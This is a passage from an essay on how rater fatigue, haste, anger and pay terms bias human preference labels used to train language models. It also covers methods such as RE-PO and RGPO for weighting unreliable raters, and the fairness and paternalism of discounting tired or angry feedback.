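The drift-diffusion model can explain why haste would have this effect. Suppose that, out of habit, raters start with their running total 0.25 units towards the answer they would reject on reflection. An ordinary rater, with a threshold of 1, usually has time to overcome this and chooses the better answer 79% of the time, down from 88% without the habit. A rushed rater has a threshold of only 0.5, so the same habit starts them halfway to the wrong answer. They choose the better answer 46% of the time, down from 73%, so most such raters would be wrong.

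Quick user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, may be especially prone to bias. If users slightly favor confident or flattering answers at first, those who click without thinking will show that preference more than those who stop to consider.

### Pay per task and the fear of dismissal

A calm, rested rater may also hurry to earn more. Suppose reading a pair takes one unit of time and each comparison earns the same fee. An ordinary rater needs 1.76 units per comparison, and a rushed one, with half the caution, needs 1.23. Rushing therefore raises hourly earnings by 43% but lowers accuracy from 88% to 73%. If nobody checks the labels, the rater keeps all the extra earnings while the developer gets less accurate labels.

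Payment by the task may be spreading to more skilled work. In Hendrix's *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), Posada, who studied data workers in Venezuela, argues that similar terms now reach even doctors and lawyers. A fixed fee gives these specialists the same reason as other raters to stop reading early, even though they know more.

Hourly pay removes this incentive only if workers are paid for all the time they work. The Telus worker whose pay stopped after five minutes was in effect working for a fixed fee. Some Outlier projects were stricter. A former worker told the Communications Workers of America that if a task had a one-hour limit and the worker exceeded it, the task expired and the worker got nothing. A worker with a minute left would therefore earn more by submitting any answer than by running over to finish the job properly. A developer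 could look for this by checking whether labels submitted just before the deadline are less consistent than earlier ones.

Short time allowances also affect which comparisons get labelled. More than 60% of the surveyed workers with time targets at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the allowance was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. If workers mostly skip long or difficult pairs, the dataset will contain too few of those pairs. Reweighting the remaining labels can't fully fix this, because the developer doesn't know what raters would have chosen for the skipped pairs.

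Fear of dismissal has a similar effect to a fee. One worker recalled a manager telling raters on Google projects, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job." In the survey, 31% of workers had been suspended, usually without pay, and 86% said the requirements for staying in good standing were unclear. When people know their employer measures speed but don't know how it measures quality, working faster is the safer choice.

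Employment terms can also affect how many raters work while tired or ill. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* cites an employee-run survey in which 85% of respondents had no sick leave, so taking a day off to rest means losing that day's wages. The letter also reports that 70% of promoted workers received no raise, and that some people turned down jobs as editors or reviewers because they had no financial reason to accept. That could leave fewer people to catch rushed colleagues' mistakes.

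### Bonuses for agreement

Developers can counter haste by rewarding accuracy, but most preference labels have no correct answer to check against. A common substitute is to reward raters for agreeing with other people. This works when everyone is looking for the same fact, but when tastes differ, it gives raters a reason to report what they expect others to say.

Suppose a rater prefers a candid answer but expects 70% of other raters to choose a warmer one. A ten-cent bonus for matching another randomly chosen rater is worth three cents on average if the rater answers honestly, and seven cents if the rater picks the warmer answer. If everyone reasons this way, a 70–30 split becomes unanimous. Training on the honest split would have produced a gap of 0.85 between the two answers' scores, but with unanimous labels the gap keeps growing until something else in training limits it. The data would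 hide a real disagreement even if the raters were rested, calm and careful.

High accuracy targets can work in the same way. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told the Communications Workers of America that raters had to reach 97% accuracy, based on instructions that didn't cover the range of AI answers they saw. If honest raters split 70–30 on a matter of taste and the official answer is the majority's, their average score on that pair is 70%. They can reach 97% only by learning what their reviewer prefers. A former Outlier worker complained that managers liked to call the projects objective when they were subjective.

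Agreement bonuses also make re-asking less useful. A rater who has learned the expected answer will repeat it the next morning, and the developer may mistake this for a stable personal preference.

### Paying raters to be careful

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, seek a way to check and reward raters without penalising unusual tastes. They assume that a rater judges some share of the pairs carefully and chooses at random for the rest. The company can't see this share, and careful judging takes effort. They note that careless labels can come from exhaustion or lack of expertise as well as a wish to save effort.

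They compare two ways of estimating the share. An expert can judge some of the same pairs, or the company can test whether the rater's own answers are consistent. Suppose a careful rater agrees with the expert on only 70% of pairs because their tastes differ. A rater who tosses a coin for half the pairs will agree on 60%. Telling these two raters apart reliably would take about 240 expert judgements.

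Repeating pairs could identify careless raters much faster. If careful raters always repeat their choices, someone who chooses at random half the time will match their earlier answer on 62.5% of repeated pairs, and has less than a 1% chance of matching ten in a row. But this calculation is too optimistic for close choices. Under the same assumptions, the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean that participants were careless 40% of the time, when they may have been careful but undecided.

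Liu and colleagues compare two ways a company can pay raters for measured care, a bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They calculate how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the company can observe care directly. With n checked labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the threshold bonus and 1/n for the steadily rising pay. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 therefore reduces the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with the bonus and to 25% with the rising pay.

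A threshold bonus gives little encouragement to people who are sure to pass or sure to fail, whereas pay that rises steadily with performance rewards any improvement. The result depends on whether raters can adjust their care by small amounts. Earlier research found that a threshold bonus works best when workers can choose only between a few fixed levels of effort. A threshold can also drive people away, as it did in Hata and colleagues' experiment.

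Paying for consistency can also reward shortcuts. Liu and colleagues assume that careless labels are random, so their model would class a rater who always picks the longer answer as perfectly careful. Exposing this habit would require planted errors.

Closer checks also burden raters. Ciraolo's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) describes a report that accuses Outlier of underpaying its workers, tracking them and passing their data to third parties without consent. Paying raters for the time a comparison takes requires much less surveillance. At $15 an hour, allowing ten paid minutes instead of five raises the wage cost of a label from $1.25 to $2.50, or by $125,000 for 100,000 labels. A developer could first test on a few hundred pairs whether the extra time changes what raters choose.

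## Can the effect of a rater's state be detected and removed?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels comparing two styles of answer, A and B. Rested raters gave 700 of them and chose A 80% of the time. Tired raters gave the other 300 and chose A 60% of the time. If the developer pools all the labels equally, A's share is 74%. Giving the tired labels half weight raises it to 76.5%, and dropping them raises it to 80%. If the labels are independent, the 20-point gap between the groups is about six times the typical sampling error, so chance is a poor explanation.

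The arithmetic is easy in this example because we know which raters were tired. A real developer has to infer that from indirect signals and then decide what the gap between the two groups means.

### Signs of fatigue, anger and haste

None of the available signals measures a rater's state directly.

| Signal | What it measures | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Time into the session | How long the rater has been working | Practice, boredom, new material or new instructions |
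| Repeated comparisons | Whether a judgement is stable | A close call, or no settled view |
| Known-answer checks | Accuracy on questions that have a right answer | Lack of knowledge |
| Self-report | What the rater is able and willing to say | Poor self-knowledge, fear of losing work |
| Wording of comments | How angry or weary the text sounds | Sarcasm, politeness, habits of speech |
| Pace and runs of identical clicks | Speed and variety | Skill, easy pairs, chance |

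Timestamps roughly show session length and breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest also tracking the share of distressing prompts among a rater's recent items, but accept that such measures can't identify a cause on their own. When raters' choices change, the timing can help narrow down the cause. The instructions are the more likely cause if every rater's choices shift on the day the developer rewrites them, whereas tiredness is more likely if each rater's choices shift late in the day and return to their earlier pattern after a break.

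Known-answer checks are more direct, because a rater who misses a planted error has probably stopped reading closely. But a developer would need about 100 checks in each condition to tell a rater who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time. A developer could collect that many across a whole workforce, but not from one rater in a single session. Raters may also learn to recognise the checks and save their attention for them.

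Asking raters about their state is easy. According to studies reviewed in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, labellers usually report their confidence reliably, although unskilled people tend to overrate themselves. But a confident rater may still be tired, and a rater who expects to lose work by admitting tiredness has a reason to deny it. The thesis also suggests measuring pupil size and heart rate, which would be harder to fake but much more intrusive.

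Wording can help detect a rater's state only when the rater writes something, and a preference label is usually just a click. Even with written complaints, software that scores emotion can make mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that sarcasm can reverse the feeling of a sentence without changing its wording, and that politeness can hide how strongly someone feels.

Pace is ambiguous in the same way as the response times described earlier. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), each rater compared 60 pairs of short stories, each roughly 500 words long, and scored them on six qualities. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest rater to 418 for the slowest. Reading both stories in 108 seconds would require a speed of about 555 words a minute, more than twice an ordinary speed. The researchers kept this rater's data because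 the rater was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace throughout. The steady pace is evidence against a rush at the end, but someone who skimmed from the start could also have kept a steady pace.

Long runs of the same label are another warning sign. Abdulmumin and colleagues counted runs of five or more and found more of them in the later batches. In preference labelling, such a count should be compared with what chance would produce. If the developer places the two answers at random, a careful rater's left and right clicks will look like coin tosses, and a session of 50 comparisons will typically contain one or two runs of five or more. A run of ten occurs by chance in only about 4% of sessions, so it is worth investigating.

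An imperfect detector weakens the correction. Suppose that in the opening example a detector catches 80% of the tired labels but wrongly flags 20% of the rested ones. It flags 380 labels, 140 of them from rested people. Deleting all 380 raises A's share from 74% to 78%. A perfect detector would raise it to 80% and delete only 300 labels.

### Estimating reliability from disagreement

Many datasets contain none of these signals, so researchers often use the labels to estimate how far to trust each rater. The standard approach goes back to the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who in 1979 published a way to estimate the true labels and the raters' error rates together. Each would be easy to estimate if the other were known, so their method alternates between the two.

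Take three raters who each label the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 40 pairs. The third rater disagrees with the other two on another 40, the first is alone on ten, and the second is alone on the last ten. A simple version of the method then goes as follows:

1. Treat the majority's choice as the truth for now.
2. Count how often each rater matches it. The first two score 90% and the third scores 60%.
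3. Use these scores to work out how likely each majority is to be right. Where only the third rater dissents, the majority is right with a probability of 98%. Where the first dissents, the majority includes the unreliable third rater, and the probability is only 60%.
4. Score the raters again, using these probabilities in place of certainties. The third rater falls to 52%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

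The third rater's score ends at 50%, so the method gives their labels no weight. That would be right if they were tossing a coin, but they could have produced the same labels and score by reading every answer and preferring warmth where the other two preferred brevity, if the warmer answer was also the briefer one half the time.

### RE-PO and RGPO

Two recent methods adapt this idea to language models. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, let the model being trained take the place of the other raters, so the method works even if each pair has only one label. For each label, they calculate a confidence w that it is correct:

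w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here p is the model's current probability that the answer the rater chose is better, and η is the rater's estimated reliability. The method trains the model with these confidences, then resets each rater's reliability to the average confidence in that rater's labels, and repeats.

Suppose a rater has a reliability of 0.8 and picks an answer to which the model gives only a 10% chance. RE-PO gives this label a confidence of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31. The label's push on the model is then 0.21 (0.31 minus 0.10), compared with 0.90 (one minus 0.10) in ordinary training. If the model had already given the chosen answer a 90% chance, the push would fall much less, from 0.10 to 0.07. RE-PO therefore mainly weakens labels that contradict what the model has learned so far.

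Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to direct preference optimisation and tested it on MultiPref, the dataset with 227 raters. They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The benchmark's length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Ordinary training | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
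| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, raw | 39.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B, length-controlled | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B, raw | 26.4% | 28.8% |

These gains are useful, and they persisted with a different AI judge. On another dataset, though, the gain depended heavily on the reliability assumed at the start. RE-PO raised Mistral's length-controlled score from 28.5% to 35.5% with a starting value of 0.9, but only to about 31% with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55.

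Cao and colleagues also prove that the method recovers each rater's true reliability, but they assume in the proof that the model's predictions already match people's real preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a method called RGPO that is closer to Dawid and Skene's. It gives each rater a table of probabilities instead of a single number. For each estimated true answer ("A", "B" or "tie"), the table records how often the rater gives each of the three answers, so it can represent someone who calls too many ties. RGPO averages the rater's chances of being right in the three cases to get a reliability score. It then gives a pair more weight in training when reliable raters agree about it. In the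 version they tested most, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.51.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled score from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. When Huang and colleagues kept the weights for agreement but removed the reliability estimates, the scores fell to 35.8% and 42.5%, so most of the benefit came from estimating how reliable each rater was. Simply removing the labels that raters said they were least confident about produced smaller gains than RGPO (36.1% and 45.2%) and slightly lowered the raw AlpacaEval score, so self-reported confidence helped only modestly.

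### A score for the rater, not the hour

Neither method uses the rater's state. Each gives a rater one score for the whole dataset, so their morning and evening labels count as equally trustworthy.

For questions with a right answer, it is easy to calculate how far a single accuracy score per rater distorts the weights of their labels. Suppose a rater gives 70% of their labels while rested, with 80% accuracy, and the other 30% while tired, with 60% accuracy. Their overall accuracy is 74%, which gives every label a weight of 1.05 under the log-odds rule. Scored separately, the rested labels would have a weight of 1.39 and the tired ones 0.41. The single score therefore undervalues the rested labels by a quarter and gives the tired ones about two and a half times the weight they should have.

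A developer could treat the same rater in the morning and late in a shift as two raters, but each would then have fewer labels. With 20 labels, an accuracy of 60% has a typical error of 11 percentage points. Huang and colleagues had this problem even without splitting raters. Most of the raters with very low scores on MultiPref had labelled only a few pairs, too few for a stable estimate. Estimating one average effect of late hours for the whole workforce and applying it to everybody would be more practical, though it would ignore differences between raters.

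The methods also treat dissent as error. Both assume that each pair has a true preference, which raters report more or less accurately. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical device and don't claim that every question has one correct answer. But RGPO still removes contested cases, because it drops ties from training. It inferred ties on 29% of MultiPref pairs, while a simple combination of the votes gave ties on 12%. If tired people want something different and are in the minority, their labels will look unreliable.

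*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, AAAI 2024) suggests that agreement among raters is a poor guide to which examples are worth training on. The researchers had 50 people judge each pair of short clips of a simulated body trying to stand, walk or run. They then trained reward models on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs or 100 pairs with the lowest agreement. Each task has a built-in score, so they could check the resulting behaviour without relying on human opinion. In the table, 1 represents the performance of a system trained directly on the built-in score.

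| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 that people agreed on most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 that people agreed on least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on random pairs worked better than training on high-agreement pairs on two tasks and about as well on the third, possibly because people agree most about easy pairs, which teach a reward model little about close calls. The lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst results, so disagreement was some sign of less useful data.

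This counts against filtering by agreement more than against RE-PO or RGPO, which try to identify reliable people. Each label in the experiment was also the majority view of 50 people, so the vote had already removed most individual mistakes. The experiment also involved a walking figure, which is very different from a chatbot. Still, it included a comparison with an outside standard, which Ghafouri and colleagues' filtering study lacked, and that comparison shows that cleaner-looking labels don't necessarily lead to better behaviour.

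### Systems that use the rater's state

A few systems account for a labeller's current state, but their designers have tested them only on simulated people. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* describes a system that sends each item to the labeller predicted to do best at that moment, based on past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The paper tested it with three groups of 30 simulated labellers on five standard datasets, including handwritten digits and wine quality.

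The thesis assumes that a labeller's accuracy rises by 6% for each point their mood is above their own average on a ten-point scale, and falls by 6% for each point below it. To be cautious, it sets this figure lower than the one in the workplace research mentioned earlier. It also assumes that fatigue lowers accuracy after 50 labels and again after every 20 more, by 2% each time in one version and 4% in another. After 150 labels, a labeller has lost 12% or 24%. The author found no measurements on which to base the fatigue numbers.

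The full system produced 37% more correct labels in the first version, and 42% more in the second, than a system that chose labellers by past accuracy alone. The models trained on those labels improved much less, by about 2.5% and 3.7%. The full system had access to the rules that governed the simulated labellers, so it was almost certain to do better. The comparison system also ignored workload, so it could keep giving work to the labeller with the best record until that labeller was exhausted. A simple rota might have achieved much of the same gain without measuring mood.

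*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of when an AI system should classify an image itself and when it should pass it to a human expert. The paper's system, FALCON, takes as input the image and the number of images the expert has already judged. It learns by trial and error to pass on the images where the expert helps most, while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits. It did better than existing methods on four datasets, whatever share of the images went to the expert.

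These experts were simulated too. Their accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. On a set of everyday images, it peaks at 80–100% and can fall towards 40–50% within a session of at most 200 images, whereas the better-controlled studies of real workers found changes of at most a few percentage points over a few hours. When a simulated expert makes a mistake, the program picks one of the wrong answers at random, so fatigue can only add noise. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if tired people's mistakes leaned in one direction.

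Both systems are designed to prevent bad labels rather than discount them afterwards. A developer could do the same by giving raters long and difficult comparisons early in a shift and easy ones later. The developer would only need to track the time, and would not have to give any rater's judgement less weight.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Even if the developer knows which 300 of the 1,000 labels came from tired raters, whether to discount those labels still depends on why the raters chose A less often.

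One explanation is that tired raters make more mistakes. In this case, 80% of them prefer A, the same share as among rested raters, but two-thirds of their clicks are random. The share choosing A is then one-third of 80% plus two-thirds of 50%, which is 60%. The right figure for both groups would be 80%.

Alternatively, tired raters may have different preferences. Suppose they all read carefully and choose the answer they prefer, but 20 in every 100 have switched from A to B, perhaps because B is shorter. The share choosing A is again 60%, but now the 80% figure is right only for rested readers. If 30% of the model's users are tired when they read its answers, 74% of all users prefer A, which matches the pooled data. Deleting the tired raters' labels would then introduce an error.

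The labels fit both explanations equally well. A million more of the same kind would make the two percentages more precise but would not favour either explanation. Another possible explanation is that tired raters have stopped trying to impress anyone and report their real taste, while rested raters reward long answers because they think they ought to. In that case, the developer should delete the 700 rested labels.

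### A theorem about behaviour and preferences

This is an instance of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied programs that watch what people do and try to infer what they want. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants, by giving every possible action in every situation a score. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that explains it:

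p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner, meaning a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour, that connects the two. One such planner produces the same behaviour no matter what the person wants. So behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what someone wants. More observation can't help, because they already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

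In the example, π is "choose A 80% of the time when rested and 60% when tired". (The formal result concerns people who always act the same way in the same situation, but the reasoning also applies to percentages.) One pair combines a constant preference with a planner that becomes erratic in the evening, while another combines a changing preference with a planner that never errs.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

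- The person wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails.

The explanations that raters are never wrong and that they are always wrong are both short, because a program can build either one directly from the raters' behaviour with almost no extra code. A sensible explanation is longer because it has to include details such as how strongly tiredness affects different judgements. For any sensible explanation, there is also one of nearly the same length in which the rater wants the opposite and chooses against those wants. A developer who favours the simplest explanation might therefore accept one of the first two.

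The proof holds only for computer languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, because the length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are always longer than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree about each other's mistakes, which is possible only because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that an observer has to supply them, since they can't come from the observations. Asking raters which of their labels were mistakes doesn't avoid the problem, because the answers are more behaviour to interpret, and people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

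Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters report a shared truth with errors. It can separate reliable raters from unreliable ones because, under that assumption, when raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

A developer can choose between the two explanations by adding a modest assumption and collecting labels to test it. For example, the developer might assume that preferences repeat, at least while the person is in the same state, and that random mistakes don't. The developer would then ask tired raters about the same pairs on another evening when they are tired, and again after they have rested.

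The table shows what each explanation predicts if rested raters always choose the answer they prefer. The third row adds a case where a quarter of tired raters stop reading and always pick B, the shorter answer.

| What happens when raters are tired | Choose A | Same choice when tired again | Same choice when rested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of clicks are random | 60% | 56% | 67% |
| Twenty in every 100 come to prefer B | 60% | 100% | 80% |
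| A quarter always pick the shorter answer | 60% | 100% | 80% |

Asking raters the same question again separates random clicking from a change of taste or a fixed shortcut. It can't separate those two from each other, because both produce the same answer every time. Random clicking would be harder to identify in real data, because rested people also contradict themselves.

To distinguish raters who read the answers and like brevity from raters who go by length, the developer can plant a serious factual error in some of the short answers. Raters who read the answers will mostly reject the faulty ones, while those who go by length will keep choosing them. The test also relies on the assumption that people who want information don't want it to be false. Few would dispute that, so it is a much safer basis for discounting feedback than the assumption that tired people's wishes don't count. It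 is about as safe to assume that a choice made without reading the answers is a mistake.

These tests would not resolve every disagreement between tired and rested ratings. If tired raters read everything, catch the planted errors and consistently prefer the shorter answer, collecting more labels will not show whether their rested or their tired preference is the real one. The developer then has to decide which readers the model should serve.

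### An experiment on state-based weighting

No published study has used real people's labels to compare reward models trained with and without weights for rater state. The following design would make this comparison for tiredness.

A trial run should use simulated raters, so that the developer knows the right answer. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates raters for robot tasks, each with one weakness. One reverses 10% of its choices by accident, another gives too much weight to the end of a clip, and others skip pairs in which both clips are poor or call near-ties equal. The learning methods tested coped fairly well with ties and skipped pairs but often did badly when raters made mistakes. A developer could simulate one workforce that makes more mistakes when tired and another whose preferences change, then check whether the planned analysis can tell them apart.

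For the main study, 220 raters could each work four labelling sessions on different days, two at the start of a shift and two at the end, in random order. They would do their usual work during the rest of the shift. Randomizing the order would separate the effect of practice at the labelling task from that of tiredness. With ten new comparisons in each session, the study would produce 4,400 rested labels and 4,400 tired ones, enough to detect a shift of about three percentage points if the labels are close to independent. At three minutes each, the labels would take 440 hours and cost $12,320 to $39,600 at the rates of $28 to $90 an hour used earlier.

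A study should randomize which pairs each rater sees early or late, their order, and which answer appears on the left. Every session after the first should repeat a few comparisons from earlier sessions, so that some raters judge the same pair twice while tired and others judge it once while rested and once while tired. Some pairs should contain planted errors.

The developer would then train five reward models on the same labels.

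| Treatment of the labels | What it tests |
|---|---|
| All at full weight | The starting point for comparison |
| Tired labels at half weight | Whether discounting helps |
| Half weight for the same number of labels, chosen at random | Whether any change comes merely from using less data |
| Weights based on each rater's overall reliability | Whether knowing the hour adds anything to knowing the rater |
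| All at full weight, with the rater's state as an input | Whether tired raters want something different |

Testing the models only against other rested raters would unfairly favour the model trained with tired ratings discounted, because removing tired labels automatically brings a model closer to rested judgement. The developer should therefore use three kinds of test. The first should use new pairs with planted errors, where the right answer is known. The second should use judgements from people who have plenty of time and explain their choices. The third should use real users' ratings of answers to their own questions, with results for tired users reported separately. The developer should fix the weights and the criteria for success before looking at any results.

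Discounting would pass the test if the half-weight model caught more planted errors than the model trained on randomly weighted labels, and served tired users no worse. If it better predicted the judgements people make when rested but served tired users worse, the developer should keep the labels and record the rater's state with them. If the two models did equally well, the rater's state would be no reason to treat the labels differently.

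The same plan would work for haste, with randomly assigned time limits in place of early and late sessions. Anger is harder to study because inducing it raises ethical problems, and a film clip produces only anger unrelated to the material being rated.

Discounting tired raters' labels may bring little benefit. If tired raters differ from rested ones by three points, and half the labels are tired, counting all labels equally shifts the overall share by 1.5 points. Giving the tired labels half weight reduces that shift to one point. The resulting reward models would disagree only on close calls. With 10,000 test pairs, and models that pick different answers on 5% of them, the smallest difference in accuracy the developer could detect would be about half a percentage point. If discounting gained less than that, counting every label equally would lose very little accuracy.

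## Who decides which states count

Discounting labels given by tired people may improve accuracy very little, but it would still reduce those people's influence. Someone also has to choose which states to discount. Data cannot settle whether a developer should discount anger but not delight, or fatigue but not boredom, and one objection is that making this choice is paternalistic.

### When discounting is paternalistic

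Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Seat-belt laws are a common example, because they make drivers protect themselves whether or not they want to.

Some discounting fits this definition. Suppose an assistant adapts to its user's feedback, and at 1 a.m. the user tells it to stop suggesting breaks and to give shorter answers. If the developer has set the assistant to ignore feedback after midnight, on the theory that people think better in the morning, the user will keep getting long answers and suggestions to take breaks. The request affected only the user, and the developer overruled it for the user's benefit. If the critics of the inner rational agent are right, the developer can't claim to be following what the user really wants.

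A hired rater is different because the answer she picks usually doesn't affect her. A developer who halves the weight of her label is trying to help the model's users.

She may still have a good complaint, but it would be about unfair treatment or lost influence. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a report for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva writes that many crowdwork platforms pay by the task, and only if the client approves the work. A mark against her label could cost her the fee, even if she had read both answers carefully. She might also want the model to work well for people like her, especially if few other raters speak her language.

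A developer can reply that giving a rater's feedback less weight doesn't override her. She has still said which answer she prefers, and the developer has only decided how much her preference reveals about what users want. A juror makes the same kind of judgment when he trusts a witness less because it was dark at the time.

This reply works when people are giving evidence but not when they are giving instructions, because the point of telling an assistant to be brief is to make it brief. It also fails if the developer has promised raters the final say, a role Coyne calls authority, because counting a vote at half its value overrides part of it.

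A developer who discounts tired raters' labels may claim only to be weighing evidence while acting on an opinion about what is good for tired people. If those labels turned out to be the better guide to what satisfies tired users, a developer interested in evidence would give them more weight when training the model for those users. A developer who still discounted them, believing that tired people ought to read a full page of explanation, would be paternalistic towards users such as a nurse coming off a night shift.

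Users can decide for themselves which states count. Someone who gets irritable at night might ask their assistant to hold late feedback until morning. But if they insist at one in the morning that this time they mean it, the developer has to decide which request to follow. A sensible compromise is to apply the feedback that night and ask the next day whether to keep it. A user who asks for shorter answers then gets them right away, and one bad night doesn't change the assistant permanently.

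### Who would lose influence

Fatigue and haste often come from working conditions, so a rule that discounts tired or rushed feedback would most affect the people with the worst conditions. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 companies that supply human data work. Twenty of these are based in the United States, but many such companies recruit worldwide, and people in poorer countries do much of the work.

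Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on how they treat workers, had assessed four of the 30 and scored all four below five out of ten. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, told SOMO that parts of Fairwork's evaluation were too subjective and that contributors to its Remotasks platform choose when and how much they work. People who need the money and have to take tasks whenever they appear benefit less from that freedom.

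Fairwork surveyed crowdworkers around the world and found that those in the Global South had substantially worse conditions than those in the North, even when they did the same tasks for the same client and performed as well or better. The survey wasn't about preference labels, but it is a reason not to treat a rater's country or contract as a sign of unreliability.

Nobody seems to have compared the preference labels of well-treated and badly treated raters. If the labels do differ, it may be because the raters have different standards. The less consistent raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' data were also more lenient about harm, so a developer who removed them would make the dataset more consistent but would also be choosing a stricter standard for harm.

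A rule can cut a whole region's influence without mentioning regions. Suppose a developer buys 5,000 labels from each of two regions. Raters in one region work by day, while raters in the other work at night to overlap with office hours at the client's headquarters. The developer gives half weight to any label made between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. local time.

| | Labels | Share who prefer the blunter answer | Influence with equal weights | Influence under the rule |
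|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-shift region | 5,000 | 60% | 50% | 67% |
| Night-shift region | 5,000 | 35% | 50% | 33% |
| **Both regions** | **10,000** | | **47.5% prefer it** | **51.7% prefer it** |

The gentler answer wins with equal weights, but the rule changes the winner to the blunter one. But the example doesn't show that the night-shift raters were tired. People who always work at night may sleep well during the day, and the two regions may have different ideas about politeness.

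The developer could prevent this by holding each region's total weight constant. If half of a region's labels were made at night, those labels could get a weight of 0.67 and the daytime labels 1.33. Night labels would then count half as much as day labels from the same region, but the region would keep its full influence. In the example, where one region works only at night, this correction would restore all its labels to full weight and the rule would have no effect. That is the right result, because without daytime labels from the region, the developer can't tell fatigue from local taste.

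Similar problems arise within a region. A carer who can work only after the children are asleep gives most of her labels late at night. A system that counts only labelling hours will classify a man as rested even if he starts after eight hours at another job. Someone with a chronic illness may be tired most of the time, including when they use a chatbot themselves, so a developer who waits for their rested judgement may rarely get it.

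Treating everyone by the same rule isn't always a defence. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling against the delivery company Deliveroo. A court in Bologna found that its system unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. The case concerned access to work, not the weight of anyone's opinion, but the same issue would arise if a platform offered fewer tasks to raters whose labels it discounted.

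### Dismissing people because they are angry

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads people to believe a speaker less than they should. It is a form of epistemic injustice, her term for a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things. While Srinivasan's idea of affective injustice concerns the burden of having to hold back justified anger, Fricker's concerns the listener, who fails to learn something true because of who is saying it or how.

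A filter for angry feedback could unfairly discount some groups' feedback on a large scale without anyone intending it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) quote a warning from the preamble to the EU's AI Act that people express emotions very differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary. Software that learned to recognise anger from one group's messages might flag another group's ordinary bluntness, and people in that group would then have to be more polite than everyone else for the same complaint to count.

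Discounting is not always unjust in Fricker's sense, because her definition requires prejudice. If a developer checked 1,000 complaints and found that those containing insults were less often about a real fault, it would have evidence for giving them less weight. Discounting would start to look like prejudice if the developer had never checked, or kept the rule after learning it was wrong for one group.

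Developers also owe something to the people who use the model. For example, raters might compare 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, where one answer in each pair gives a dangerous dose. If rested raters prefer the dangerous answer 10% of the time and tired raters 25% of the time, using tired raters instead of rested ones adds 150 labels that reward a dangerous answer. A patient who takes the wrong dose has a much stronger complaint than a rater whose label counted for less.

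In cases like this, the developer can look up the right dose, regardless of who gave the label or what mood they were in, and so avoid choosing between the rater and the patient. The conflict remains for questions of taste, which have no answer to look up, but the case for overruling anyone is also weaker there.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

The European Union's AI Act limits what companies may do to find out a rater's state. It bans using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

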